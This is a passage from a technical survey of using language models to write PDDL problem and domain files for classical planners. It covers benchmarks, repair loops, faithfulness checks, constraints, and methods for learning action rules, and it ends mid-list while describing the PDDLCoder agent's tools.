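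The cause of the failures is less clear in Termes, where LLM+P solved four tasks. Liu and colleagues give a second figure only for domains where the optimal planner timed out. They give none for Termes, which suggests that the failures there came from translation errors.

In *DUPLEX* (2026), Hua, Gu and colleagues reran LLM+P on these domains with GPT-4o, a newer model. They used a version of LAMA that stops at the first plan it finds, with a limit of 500 seconds. The score in Termes rose from 20% to 90%. In Floortile it was only 15%, and in blocks world, Grippers, Storage and Tyreworld the scores matched LLM+P's 2023 results with the fallback planner. Because both the model and the planner's settings changed, the results don't show which change raised the Termes score.

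The same work gives further evidence that translation was the main problem in Floortile. DUPLEX, the system that Hua and colleagues propose, solved 85% of the Floortile tasks with the same planner settings, so the planner could solve most of them when given a suitable file. In DUPLEX, a small model with 8 billion parameters extracts only the objects, relations and states from the description. An ordinary script then turns these into a PDDL problem file, which rules out errors such as missing parentheses. If the planner fails, GPT-4o repairs the file. Over eight domains, DUPLEX solved 97.5% of the tasks with these repairs and 83.8% without them, compared with 71.9% for LLM+P.

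Competition tasks are also easier to translate than ordinary requests. In the five-block problem, almost every sentence corresponds to one fact in the problem file. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) reports that models had more difficulty with natural-sounding descriptions, and warns that formulaic ones like this can lead researchers to overestimate what models can do.

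Household tasks are also difficult because their descriptions leave out facts that a person would take for granted, such as that a running microwave has its door closed. Hua and colleagues tested four kinds of household task and found that LLM+P solved 20.0% of the tasks, while GPT-4o planning directly solved 27.2%. LLM+P solved none of the cleaning or office tasks. Most of LLM+P's failures probably came from its problem files, because DUPLEX solved 83.5% of the tasks with the same planner. Some timeouts may have occurred because the planner had to find optimal plans.

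### The tidying robot

Liu and colleagues also tried LLM+P on a real home robot with one gripper. The user wanted it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can from the side table. The prompt included the positions of the objects and the distances between places, such as 10 from the coffee table to the side table and 20 from the coffee table to the pantry.

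GPT-4's own plan was to take the bottle to the pantry and then go back for the can, at a total cost of 31. In the LLM+P plan, which had a cost of 22, the robot carried the bottle towards the side table, put it down, dropped the can into the recycling bin, picked up the bottle and took it to the pantry. Putting the bottle down adds two actions, but the side table and the bin are on the way to the pantry, so the robot avoids a return trip.

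GPT-4's plan would also have completed the task, so the planner's benefit here was a more efficient plan. A single task shows that the method can work on a real robot, but not how often. The demonstration also depended on a prompt that contained all the relevant facts about the home. A robot in an unfamiliar house would first have to find out where things are and how far apart they are.

### Translating only the goal

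*Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) explored a similar idea in early 2023. A model broke a request into smaller parts and wrote a goal in PDDL, which a planner then solved. On SayCan, a set of requests to a kitchen robot such as fetching a drink, the method got 89.3% right, compared with 86.4% for ordinary chain of thought. However, accuracy rose by 2.9 points when the model wrote the plan itself from the same kind of prompt, so the planner did not improve accuracy on this dataset. Liu and colleagues point out that SayCan is an easy test because it has only three actions.

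Xie, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied goal translation in more detail in *Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models*, using versions of GPT-3.5. The prompt contained the rules in PDDL and, in most tests, one worked example. When a request described each block's position explicitly, the model wrote the right goal 99% of the time. When the request listed the blocks of each stack in order, from the top or the bottom, the figure fell to 52%, mainly because the model tended to reverse lists that began at the top. When several blocks had the same colour, it was right less than 15% of the time.

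The model did well on some vague requests that depend on general knowledge. For example, it produced a correct goal every time for setting a table for two. It was much less reliable when it had to work out where something was. When asked to put a keychain on the sofa that held a certain book, it was right 59% of the time if the book was in a box on the sofa, and 53% of the time if the book was inside two boxes.

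Translation accuracy also depended heavily on the worked example. The model translated goals with 12 blocks correctly 99% of the time when the example had 12 blocks, but only 32% of the time when the example had four. LLM+P assumes only a simple example, so this could be a weakness on large tasks, although newer models may depend less on the example.

More recent models do well on short goals. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six translated more than 92% of them correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. That is accurate enough for many uses, but even the best model got about one goal in 25 wrong.

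### What the planner guarantees

A sound planner produces a plan that is correct for the two PDDL files. The plan does what the user requested only if the problem file means the same as the request and the domain file describes the robot's actions correctly.

The other guarantees have the same condition. An optimal plan is the best one for the problem in the file, which may not be the best way to do what the user wants. A complete planner may also prove that no plan exists for an easy task because the translation left out a necessary fact.

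Some translation errors are obvious from the planner's response. Suppose GPT-4 had reversed one part of the five-block goal, writing `(on b2 b1)` instead of `(on b1 b2)`. The goal would then require both b2 and b4 to be directly on b1, which the rules do not allow, so the planner would find no plan.

If GPT-4 had left out `(on b3 b5)`, the planner could have returned a plan of 12 actions that builds the first stack and leaves b3 on the table. This plan would be valid and optimal for the file, so a validator using the same file would accept it. Only a comparison with the original request would reveal the mistake.

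A small omission can also make the planner minimize the wrong thing. The last line of the tidying robot's problem file sets total cost as the quantity to minimize. Without that line, an optimal planner would normally minimize the number of actions. Going to the pantry first takes fewer actions, so the planner would have chosen the kind of plan that cost 31.

Sometimes a goal matches the words of a request but not what the user probably meant. Xie and colleagues gave their model requests to put one book next to another. Unless the request said that the second book should stay where it was, the model tended to write a goal that moved both books to a new place. The books would end up next to each other, but the user might not expect the second one to move.

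The last stage of LLM+P is not guaranteed to be correct either, because GPT-4 can omit or change a step when it translates the planner's actions back into English. This risk does not arise if a robot's software uses the planner's output directly.

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They call their method faithful because the planner derives the plan from the written goal, so the goal explains the plan. For LLM+P, it matters more whether the problem file is faithful to the request. Lyu and colleagues do not claim to guarantee this, and they describe the translation stage as opaque.

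Better models have not removed the problem. Rosa and colleagues note that a planner may be able to solve a file that still contains the wrong starting situation, a slightly wrong goal or the wrong quantity to minimize. In their tests, files written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 often passed all the automatic checks, including a review by a language model, but matched the reference files less consistently, especially for tasks that involve time or numerical quantities.

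## Checking that the translated problem is the one that was asked

A planner works only from the files it receives, so a formalization system needs a way to check whether the problem file is faithful, meaning that it describes the requested task. Software can detect many mistakes in a problem file, but the most harmful ones look exactly like a correct translation.

### A valid plan for the wrong task

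Suppose that someone tells a hospital robot to take a blood sample to the lab and a lunch tray to ward 3. The goal should be:

```
(:goal (and (at sample lab) (at tray ward3)))
```

A translation of this request can fail in three ways:

| Mistake in the problem file | What happens |
|---|---|
| A closing parenthesis is missing | The parser reports an error |
| The starting facts leave out the only corridor to ward 3 | The planner finds no plan |
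| The goal is `(and (at sample ward3) (at tray lab))` | The planner returns a valid plan, and the robot takes the lunch to the lab |

The missing parenthesis and the missing corridor both stop the process before the robot moves, but the swapped goal doesn't. A validator using the same file would also accept the plan, so nobody notices the mistake until the deliveries arrive.

A correct translation can still result in "no plan", because people sometimes request impossible things. If ward 3 really is closed off, the correct file has no solution. A system that keeps editing the file until the planner succeeds may then replace the request with a different one.

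### Comparing a file with a reference

Researchers usually measure faithfulness by comparing the generated file with a reference file known to be correct. Comparing the text is not enough, because two correct files can use different object names, list facts in a different order or describe the goal in more or less detail.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, treat two problem files for the same domain as equivalent if some one-to-one matching of their objects gives them the same starting state and the same set of goal states. Their program tests this in three steps:

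1. It turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. Edges connect each fact to its objects and record their order, so `(on A B)` differs from `(on B A)`.
2. It completes both goals by adding every fact that must be true whenever the goal is reached.
3. It looks for a matching of objects that makes the two graphs identical.

The second step is necessary because a goal can imply facts that it doesn't state. In the three-block example, the goal was C on B and B on A. Another file's goal might add that A is on the table, C is clear and the hand is empty. With only three blocks, all of this follows from the original goal, so the files are equivalent. A file whose goal is only `(on B A)` is not equivalent, because it doesn't specify where C should be. Working out the implied facts efficiently takes separate code for each domain, and Zuo and colleagues wrote it for blocks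 world, Gripper and a simplified Floortile.

One benchmark pairs 145,918 descriptions with reference files. In 2024, 96.1% of GPT-4o's files parsed and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. Counting every solvable file as correct would have overstated its accuracy almost fourfold. Some of the files marked incorrect still described the same task as the reference. Models often added object types to domains that have none, and accuracy rose considerably when the comparison ignored types.

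Another approach is to test the plan instead of the file. The reference checker in *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) compares goals, objects and action rules, and replays the plan under the reference rules. Replaying the hospital robot's plan against the correct goal would expose the swap. A plan can pass such a test by luck even if the file is wrong, but this seems rare. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) checked 20 samples by hand in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* and found no such cases.

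Simple overlap is a weaker measure. If the hospital file has 20 facts and the swap changes two of them, the correct and incorrect files share 18 of 22 distinct facts, for a score of 82%.

### How a repair loop works

A deployed system has no reference file, so it has to rely on checks that need only the request and the two PDDL files. In a repair loop, the program runs these checks and sends any complaints back to the model. Rosa and colleagues use the following checks:

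| Check | What goes back to the model | Errors it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | A syntax error | Missing parentheses, malformed facts |
| Domain checker | The name or fact that breaks the domain's rules | Undeclared objects, unknown predicates, wrong number or type of arguments |
| Planner | Whether it found a plan | Missing starting facts, contradictory goals |
| Validator | Whether the plan is valid for this file | A faulty plan |
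| Second model call, as a critic | A list of mismatches and where they are | Wrong goals, facts that differ from the request |

If a file fails any check, the program calls the model again with the request, the domain file, the previous draft, the feedback and an instruction to make the smallest changes that fix the problem. The loop ends when the file passes every check, when the model returns the same file, or after three attempts in total.

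Only the critic compares the file with the request, so only it could catch the swapped deliveries. The validator added almost nothing in these tests, because in every run the share of files with a valid plan equalled the share with any plan, as expected from sound planners.

### Planner feedback on NL-PDDL-Bench

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, tested a loop without a critic. Their benchmark, NL-PDDL-Bench, has about 460,000 solvable tasks from 13 domains, with up to 40 objects each. They used fixed templates to generate the task descriptions from the PDDL files.

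In one example, a delivery task, the generated file has the right package, truck and destination but lacks a road between two locations. The file parses, but the truck can't move. When the planner fails, the model gets feedback about the missing connection and adds the road.

The researchers fine-tuned small models on the benchmark and then allowed up to five rounds of feedback on 1,000 test tasks. They report how often the planner succeeded on files that parsed. The figures in parentheses are successes as a percentage of all files, calculated from their results.

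| | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 (7.4) | 80.1 (68.6) | 80.7 (68.5) |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8 (20.4) | 77.2 (63.4) | 78.9 (65.3) |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4 (27.4) | 54.6 (48.4) | 58.3 (52.6) |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 37.5 (26.2) | 29.7 (19.9) | 37.6 (29.7) |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning. Feedback added little for the first three models, and for Llama it didn't change the share of all files solved. It helped GPT-OSS more, but mainly by undoing the harm from fine-tuning. The table has no results for feedback without fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much feedback alone would help.

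These scores measure whether a file has a solution, not whether it is faithful to the original task. Jiang and colleagues also report how often the plan from the generated file agreed with the plan from the reference file, but those figures don't fit their definition of agreement. Every test task has a solution, so the plans can agree only if the planner solved the generated file. But the reported agreement for the fine-tuned Llama is 80.1%, although the planner solved only 68.6% of its files.

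The same problem affects the comparison with direct planning. On delivery tasks, Llama with feedback and a planner scored 78.0%, and the best model that planned directly scored 56.8%. Llama's score appears to count any problem file that has a solution, even if the file describes the wrong task, whereas a direct plan counts only if it works for the actual task.

### Accepted files and faithful files

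Rosa and colleagues measured the percentage of files that passed every check in their loop and the percentage that matched a reference exactly, apart from object names. Each cell below gives the two percentages in that order. Each set has about 60 tasks, and the prompts included one worked example.

| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium tasks | 58 / 42 | 98 / 91 | 100 / 97 |
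| Blocks world, Gripper and Floortile, from AutoPlanBench | 75 / 71 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Depot, Logistics and Satellite, from AutoPlanBench | 48 / 65 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 67 |
| Tasks with time or numerical quantities | 73 / 7 | 97 / 13 | 100 / 22 |

Exact matching is too strict, because a file can differ from the reference and still describe the same task. Without a worked example, all of Opus's files for the Planetarium tasks were equivalent to the reference under the graph test, but only 77% matched it exactly. The low scores in the last row are therefore lower bounds on the share of faithful files. For Opus, that share could be anywhere from 22% to 100%, and the graph test can't narrow the range because it doesn't cover these domains.

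The strongest models now translate small classical tasks with formulaic descriptions almost perfectly. When given a worked example, 98% of GPT-5.5's files and 100% of Opus's were equivalent to the reference on the Planetarium tasks. These results are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 24.8%, because the 2024 test set was much larger and GPT-4o had no worked example.

The critic was much less reliable. Rosa and colleagues read 24 files themselves and agreed with its verdict on 13. The critic rejected 8 of the 17 faithful files and accepted 3 of the 7 unfaithful ones. The critic in their main experiments was GPT-4.1 mini. A stronger model may do better, but they did not report a similar check for one.

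A repair loop with a poor critic can do harm, because the model may change a correct file to fix an error that isn't there. This probably happened with GPT-4.1 mini on the Depot, Logistics and Satellite tasks. Without a worked example, the share of files that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57% during repair, while the share that passed every check rose only from 40% to 42%.

### One added sentence

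People often attach conditions to a request. Huang and colleagues studied this with CoPE, a benchmark that adds a one-sentence constraint to a standard planning task. They distinguish four types of constraint. In their example, a red block is on a blue block, a yellow block is beside them, and the task is to reverse the order of the red and blue blocks, which takes four actions.

| Type | Example of an added constraint | Effect on the plan |
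|---|---|---|
| Initial | All three blocks are on the table | Two actions are enough |
| Goal | All three blocks should end up on the table | Two actions are enough |
| Action | After moving the red block, the robot must move the yellow one next | Six actions |
| State | No stack may ever have more than one block | No plan exists |

The models either planned directly or wrote the task in one of four formal languages. PDDL has no built-in way to restrict a whole plan, so a constraint may need new predicates and preconditions. PDDL3 extends PDDL with a section for some of these constraints. For SMT (satisfiability modulo theories), the model writes Python code that describes the task as logical and numerical conditions, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them all. LTL (linear temporal logic) has operators for conditions that must hold always, eventually or in the next step. In the PDDL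 tests, the model also had to write the domain file, so mistakes in the action rules lowered the scores too.

The table shows the percentage of correct plans without and with a constraint on 100 blocks-world tasks and 100 tasks from CoinCollector, in which a player searches a house for a coin. DeepSeek-V3.2 ran in its reasoning mode.

| Output | Gemini 3 Flash, blocks world | Gemini 3 Flash, CoinCollector | DeepSeek-V3.2, blocks world | DeepSeek-V3.2, CoinCollector |
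|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 98 → 59 | 93 → 57 | 92 → 48 | 84 → 48 |
| PDDL | 97 → 60 | 90 → 52 | 65 → 39 | 52 → 23 |
| PDDL3 | 95 → 58 | 93 → 48 | 71 → 39 | 50 → 24 |
| SMT | 42 → 24 | 75 → 40 | 4 → 2 | 36 → 24 |
| LTL | not tested | 97 → 36 | not tested | 95 → 35 |

Constraints lowered every score, often by about half. PDDL3 did no better than PDDL, even though it adds syntax for constraints. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models' training data contained too little PDDL3. LTL did very well without constraints but had one of the largest drops when they were added. It also suits only domains with simple actions, such as moving between rooms.

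Some models did better when they first wrote the files without the constraint and then edited them to include it. On blocks world, this raised Gemini's PDDL score with constraints from 60% to 74%, and up to three attempts at fixing reported errors raised it to 76%, compared with 59% for direct planning. Gemini gained less on CoinCollector, where its score rose from 52% to 57%, and DeepSeek-V3.2's score on blocks world fell slightly.

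Constraints also narrowed formalization's lead over direct planning on obfuscated tasks, in which names are meaningless. Without constraints, DeepSeek-V3.2 solved all of the obfuscated blocks-world tasks through PDDL and 33% by planning directly. With constraints, it solved 30% and 12%.

Unclear instructions may explain some of the lost points. The example of an initial constraint puts all three blocks on the table, although the original description puts the red block on the blue one. In CoPE, the new sentence is supposed to override the old one, but a person might reasonably ask which is right.

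### Short descriptions of large problems

Most benchmark descriptions have roughly one sentence for each fact in the problem file, but real descriptions can be far shorter than the file. For example, one sentence can describe 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in a single stack, while the PDDL takes thousands of lines. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, call problems like this unraveling problems.

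Their solution is to have the model write a Python program that generates the problem file. In their elevator tasks, every pair of floors needs a fact about which one is higher and two travel costs, one for slow elevators and one for fast ones. The core of such a program could look like this:

```
for low in range(floors):
    for high in range(low + 1, floors):
        d = high - low
        pair = f"n{low} n{high}"
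        facts.append(f"(above {pair})")
        facts.append(f"(= (travel-slow {pair}) {d + 5})")
        facts.append(f"(= (travel-fast {pair}) {3*d + 1})")
```

With 100 floors, there are 4,950 pairs, so this short loop produces 14,850 facts. In explicit translation, the model would have to write each fact itself. A second model call reviews the loops in the draft program for mistakes such as a wrong range. The computer then runs the program and passes the resulting file to a planner.

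The researchers tested this on 270 tasks from four domains. They report that the best models made no mistakes with generator programs at any task size, and that weaker models improved notably. On large tasks in two of the domains, DeepSeek-V4-Flash used 1.5 to nearly 4 times as many reasoning tokens for explicit translation as for generator programs. Token use for writing a program stayed about the same regardless of task size.

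The paper is less clear about how badly explicit translation fails. Its introduction describes drops of more than 50% even for the best models, but its results section calls those models robust. In an extra test on making sandwiches for 300 children, explicit translation still succeeded 80% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 90% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With 1,000 children, neither model could complete the task. Generator programs are therefore most clearly needed for very large tasks or weaker models.

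Splitting up a long description can help. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B correctly translated only 30% of ordinary blocks-world descriptions with 100 blocks. It translated all of them correctly when a program gave it one sentence at a time and joined the resulting lines.

In these tests, the prompts for both explicit translation and generator programs contained detailed instructions for each domain, and the elevator prompts even gave the two cost formulas. A model would not normally have such a prompt for a new domain. The planner also often crashed or ran out of time on the largest tasks, so the researchers compared the generated files with references instead of checking plans. This comparison can show that a file for 10,000 blocks is correct, but the file is of little use if no planner can solve it.

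A mistake in a loop can also affect many facts at once. In the sandwich tasks, Qwen divided the children evenly among the tables although the description assigned them differently. The resulting file would probably still have a solution, so a planner would not reveal the error.

### What only the requester can confirm

If the hospital request had been to take "the samples" to the lab, it could have meant every sample in the building or only this morning's. Each reading has its own correct problem file, which would pass every check. A critic can point out the ambiguity but can't determine which reading the person meant, and even a reference file records only its author's reading.

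Sometimes the domain file cannot express what the person wants. If it has no predicate for temperature, no problem file can require the samples to stay cold. Balyo and colleagues used six models to translate the goals of video game testers. They attribute the remaining errors to ambiguous language and to limits in what the domain could represent.

The requester can settle such questions if the system shows its interpretation in a form they can judge. For the swapped deliveries, it could display "The sample will be in ward 3 and the tray will be in the lab" and wait for approval. Fixed templates are a safer way to produce this sentence than a language model, which might reproduce the original request and hide the mistake. NL-PDDL-Bench and AutoPlanBench already use templates to turn PDDL into English, so the same technique could work here.

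Confirmation is most practical for goals, which are often short. The tasks Rosa and colleagues used averaged between one and five goal facts, but 13 to 23 starting facts or values. Reading through 14,850 facts about elevators is impractical, although a programmer could check the loop that generated them. People also find a missing condition harder to notice than a wrong one, so showing them the plan and its expected result as well may help.

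Rosa and colleagues suggest explaining the generated problem to the user and revising it through conversation, but they leave this to future work. Their results therefore don't show how many mistakes users would catch or how often users would approve a wrong file without reading it carefully.

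## Obtaining the rules of the world: who writes the domain file

Writing the domain file, which LLM+P needs in advance, is now the harder part, because models have become good at writing problem files. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, Saraiva and Kirste had two open-weight models build each problem step by step through software that checked every addition. On 2,550 tasks from three standard domains, with descriptions generated from templates, 98–100% of the problems matched the reference.

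The rules are harder to write because people rarely state them. Someone who asks for a tower of blocks doesn't add that the robot's hand must be empty before it can pick anything up. Whoever writes a domain file has to choose the predicates and give every action preconditions and effects that are consistent with each other. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) studies three domains, which together have 41 actions and more than 400 conditions and effects.

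Mistakes in the domain file also do more damage than mistakes in a problem file, which spoil only one task. The domain file is reused across tasks, so a wrong rule can corrupt every plan that involves the action it describes.

### A plan that cannot be carried out

Suppose that the author of a blocks-world domain forgets one precondition of the pick-up action, `(clear ?x)`, which says that nothing may be on top of the block:

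```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters   (?x)
  :precondition (and (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect       (and (holding ?x)
                     (not (ontable ?x))
                     (not (clear ?x))
                     (not (handempty))))
```

In the three-block task from the first section, A starts on B, and the goal is a tower with C on B and B on A. The correct plan has six actions, but with the faulty rule, four are enough:

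| Action | Why the faulty rules allow it |
|---|---|
| Pick up B | B is on the table and the hand is empty |
| Stack B on A | The arm is holding B, and nothing is on A |
| Pick up C | C is on the table and the hand is empty |
| Stack C on B | The arm is holding C, and nothing is on B |

After the second action, A is on B and B is on A, which is physically impossible. The final state still satisfies the goal, so a validator using the same file would accept the plan. The correct six-action plan is also valid under these rules, but an optimal planner will return the impossible one because it is shorter.

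A missing effect is easier to notice than a missing precondition. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning*, Mahdavi, Aoki and colleagues (2024) removed random conditions and effects from the domain files of 15 environments. The planner found no plan 14% of the time when one was removed, and about 30% of the time when three were. Removing a precondition can't make a task unsolvable, because every plan that worked before still works, so the planner doesn't reveal the error. Apart from timeouts, these failures must therefore come from missing effects.

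### Drafts that people correct

Guan and colleagues had GPT-4 draft the rules one action at a time. Each prompt contained descriptions of the domain and the action, and a list of the predicates defined so far. GPT-4 wrote the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, and explained any new predicate in English. It then went through all the actions again with the complete list of predicates, because a later action can reveal a condition that an earlier one needs. For example, the draft may not account for closed cupboards until GPT-4 reaches the action of opening one.

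The validator VAL then checked the drafts for syntax errors, and people checked them for factual errors, such as a missing effect. The people did not need to know PDDL, because GPT-4 translated the rules into English for them and their comments back into PDDL. With the corrected rules, the system solved 48 planning tasks. Guan and colleagues argue that this saves work, because people correct the rules once at the start instead of inspecting every plan.

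The human corrections were essential, at least with a smaller model. *LODGE* (Kienle, Arenz and colleagues, 2025) repeated the drafting stage with GPT-4.1-mini and fixed only the syntax by hand. The resulting domains solved none of 45 tasks. Many had two predicates for a single property, such as `appliance-on` and `appliance-off`, and actions that updated only one of them.

In *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in Off-the-Shelf LLMs*, Vyas, Graux and colleagues (2025) tested 20 older models on writing single actions. Most models usually produced valid syntax, but far fewer of their actions were equivalent to the reference versions. They suggest using models to prepare drafts for experts.

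### The commonest errors

Models make fewer mistakes when they write one action at a time. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared three ways of generating about 100 domain files with nine models. Text2World writes the whole file in one call, and NL2PDDL writes one action per call. The paper's own method, GRAN2PLAN, splits each action further into parameters, preconditions and effects. The table shows the percentage of files that parsed before and after up to three rounds of syntax correction. The last two columns give F1 scores for how closely the corrected files matched a reference.

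| | Parsed at first | Parsed after correction | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text2World | 32.4 | 87.0 | 57.1 | 60.8 |
| NL2PDDL | 64.9 | 93.3 | 64.1 | 69.8 |
| GRAN2PLAN | 61.1 | 92.7 | 63.6 | 70.0 |

GRAN2PLAN was no more accurate than NL2PDDL, although it used about 2.5 times as many model calls. Its finer steps may still help a person follow and correct the process.

Most errors in the first drafts were syntax errors, and Text2World's files often lacked the line that declares which PDDL features they use. The models fixed most of these errors when given a checker's error messages. Type errors, such as using a crate where a predicate requires a surface, were more persistent. Preconditions were less accurate than effects with all three methods, probably because descriptions usually state what an action does but leave its conditions implicit.

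A second model call to review the actions did not reliably find the missing conditions. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed actions written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the score for preconditions fell from 65.9 to 55.2. The reviewing models in these tests often recommended removing conditions that the action needed.

Scores on familiar domains can mislead, because models may have memorized the files. Chatbots can reproduce the whole blocks-world domain without being shown it. In *ALPSBench*, Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues therefore wrote 24 new domains by hand, on subjects such as firefighting and vertical farming. They gave nine models the predicates and varying amounts of information about each action, and asked them to write the actions.

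The best models' files nearly always parsed, but few had the right rules. For the 16 easy and medium domains, the researchers took up to 100 plans for each of two problems and checked whether plans from the generated domain worked in the reference domain, and vice versa. The best result was 5 of the 16 domains passing, from GPT-5-mini when it was given only the names and parameters of the actions. On the eight hard domains, the most common discrepancy was generated rules that allowed too much, usually because preconditions were missing.

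Models also had trouble finding such omissions when asked to look for them. On average, they identified a missing condition or effect 44.5% of the time, compared with 54.9% for an unnecessary one. These results suggest that omissions, which a planner cannot reveal, are also harder for a model to find by rereading the rules. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

### Trying actions in the environment

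If a program can try actions in the world, it can use the results to correct its domain file. Mahdavi and colleagues assume that the program knows the objects and the names and parameters of the actions, and that it can check in the environment whether an action is possible. The program doesn't need a correct domain file for comparison.

Their method tests a draft with random sequences of actions, called exploration walks, in both directions:

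- The program takes walks that work in the environment and checks whether the draft allows them. If it doesn't, the draft is too strict.
- It takes walks that the draft allows and tries them in the environment. If they fail, the draft is too permissive.

With the faulty pick-up rule, every walk from the environment would pass the first test, but the second test would quickly reveal the mistake. At the start of the three-block task, the draft allows three actions: unstacking A, picking up C and picking up B. The environment rejects picking up B, so a third of the draft's one-step walks fail.

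If m₁ is the share of walks that pass the first test and m₂ the share that pass the second, the draft's score is their harmonic mean,

score = 2 / (1/m₁ + 1/m₂).

An ordinary average would reward a draft with no preconditions. Such a draft allows every real walk, so m₁ is 1, but few of its own walks work. If m₂ is 0.02, the ordinary average is 0.51 and the harmonic mean is 0.04.

This score is more useful than checking whether a planner finds a plan. When the planner finds none, the failure doesn't show which rule is wrong, and a draft with one error may fail in the same way as a draft with twenty. The walk score tends to fall gradually as errors accumulate, so a program can use it to pick the better of two bad drafts. A failed walk also shows the exact action and situation where the draft and the environment differ.

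The full method works as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes five candidate problem files for one task.
2. For each of these, it writes ten candidate domain files, and the program keeps the one with the highest score.
3. The program gives GPT-4 a failed walk and a description of the state where it stopped, and GPT-4 writes ten new candidates. There are at most four rounds.
4. The program keeps the best pair of files, and GPT-4 translates the remaining tasks using the first as an example.

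On ten domains with ten tasks each, the method solved 66% of the tasks, compared with 29% when GPT-4 planned directly with chain of thought. With only one candidate at a time, the method solved 34%, so much of the gain came from having several candidates to choose from. All these figures use the best of four runs for each domain.

The method solved at least 70% of the tasks in seven domains and none in the other three. The draft had a perfect walk score in two of those three, Barman and Childsnack. The walks had at most ten random steps, so they may never have reached situations that arise late in a task. Mistakes in the problem files could also have prevented a solution. Mahdavi and colleagues acknowledge that random exploration may be insufficient. It could also be dangerous on a physical robot, so the trials would normally have to take place in a simulator.

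### Learning the rules from one demonstration

A robot's domain file also has to connect its predicates to measurements, such as the positions at which one block counts as being on another. *One Demo Is All It Takes* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PDDLLM, which derives both predicates and actions from a single recorded demonstration and a short description of the task.

The program first generates many possible arrangements of objects and uses a physics simulator to discard the impossible ones. It divides the rest into regions, and GPT-4o turns these into predicates such as `is_on`. The program then uses the boundaries of a region to test whether its predicate is true. It combines these predicates with "not", "for all" and "there exists", for example to express that nothing is on top of a block.

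Next, the program applies the predicates to every time step of the demonstration. In one example, this reduces a recording of more than 1,000 steps to two logical states. Each change of state marks an action, and GPT-4o writes the action's preconditions and effects. The program generates ten domain files this way and discards any that fail when used. If several remain, GPT-4o chooses among them by vote.

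In tests on more than 1,200 tasks in nine simulated environments, including stacking, cooking burgers and building bridges, PDDLLM solved 93.3% within 50 seconds per task. The best of the GPT-4o planners without a domain file solved 52.5%. When GPT-4o received PDDLLM's rules but had to find the plan itself, it solved 69.9%, so both the rules and the planner contributed. With an expert's domain files, the planner solved 95.7%, but the expert had produced them by refining PDDLLM's files, so this result doesn't show how PDDLLM compares with rules written from scratch.

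The demonstration has to include every action the task requires. Building a bridge involves picking up, stacking and aligning blocks. With a demonstration of picking up alone, PDDLLM solved none of the bridge tasks. Adding stacking raised its success rate to 20%, and adding alignment raised it to 86.7%. A successful demonstration also doesn't show which conditions were necessary. If the robot only ever picks up blocks with nothing on top, the model has to decide whether this was a requirement or a coincidence.

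### Checking layers of rules in a simulator

LODGE develops the rules while it plans. Kienle and colleagues designed it for long tasks, where the model may do better with a few broad actions than with dozens of detailed ones. LODGE assumes a library of robot skills, a simulator and a set of predicates that software can check in the simulator.

The model first writes a small domain file with high-level actions, and the system produces a plan from it. Each action either corresponds to one skill or becomes a smaller planning problem with its own, more detailed rules. For example, grasping an object could be broken down into approaching it, closing the gripper and lifting it.

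The layers can be inconsistent. Suppose the high-level rule for picking up an object lists only one effect, that the robot holds the object, but the detailed steps also open a drawer. The next high-level action may depend on the drawer being closed, so the model has to add the opened drawer to the high-level rule's effects.

The system runs each skill in the simulator and compares the result with the effects listed in the rules. If they differ, or the skill fails, the system uses another model call, which includes the history, to determine whether the fault is in an action's rules or in the choice of skill. It then returns to the layer at fault and replans, up to 20 times per task.

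Kienle and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on logistics and household tasks:

| | Logistics | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | 1 of 21 | 3 of 24 |
| Direct planning with simulator feedback | 17 of 21 | 13 of 24 |
| Guan and colleagues' method, without human correction | 0 of 21 | 0 of 24 |
| LODGE | 20 of 21 | 13 of 24 |

Most of LODGE's advantage over direct planning therefore seems to come from the simulator. But unlike direct planning, LODGE also produces rules it can reuse in later tasks. Keeping the rules from earlier logistics tasks reduced the average number of input tokens per solved task from 54,000 to 31,000.

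In these tests, the model proposed the plans itself. When it also received plans from a classical planner as suggestions, the logistics result fell from 20 tasks to 15. Kienle and colleagues explain that a planner may produce plans that rely on flaws in the draft rules, as in the four-action plan above, whereas a model might propose something more sensible. The simulator also cannot check predicates that the model invents, because no software exists to test them.

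### An agent with planning tools

PDDLCoder works without an environment or a demonstration. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, gave a model tools for editing PDDL files, much like those of a coding agent. The input is an English description of the domain and the task, together with the names and basic parameters of the actions. The agent writes both files and chooses which tool to use next, for up to 50 steps:

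- An editor rejects any change that introduces a syntax error.
- Fast Downward looks for a plan for up to a minute. If none exists, the agent gets details such as how many actions were ever possible.
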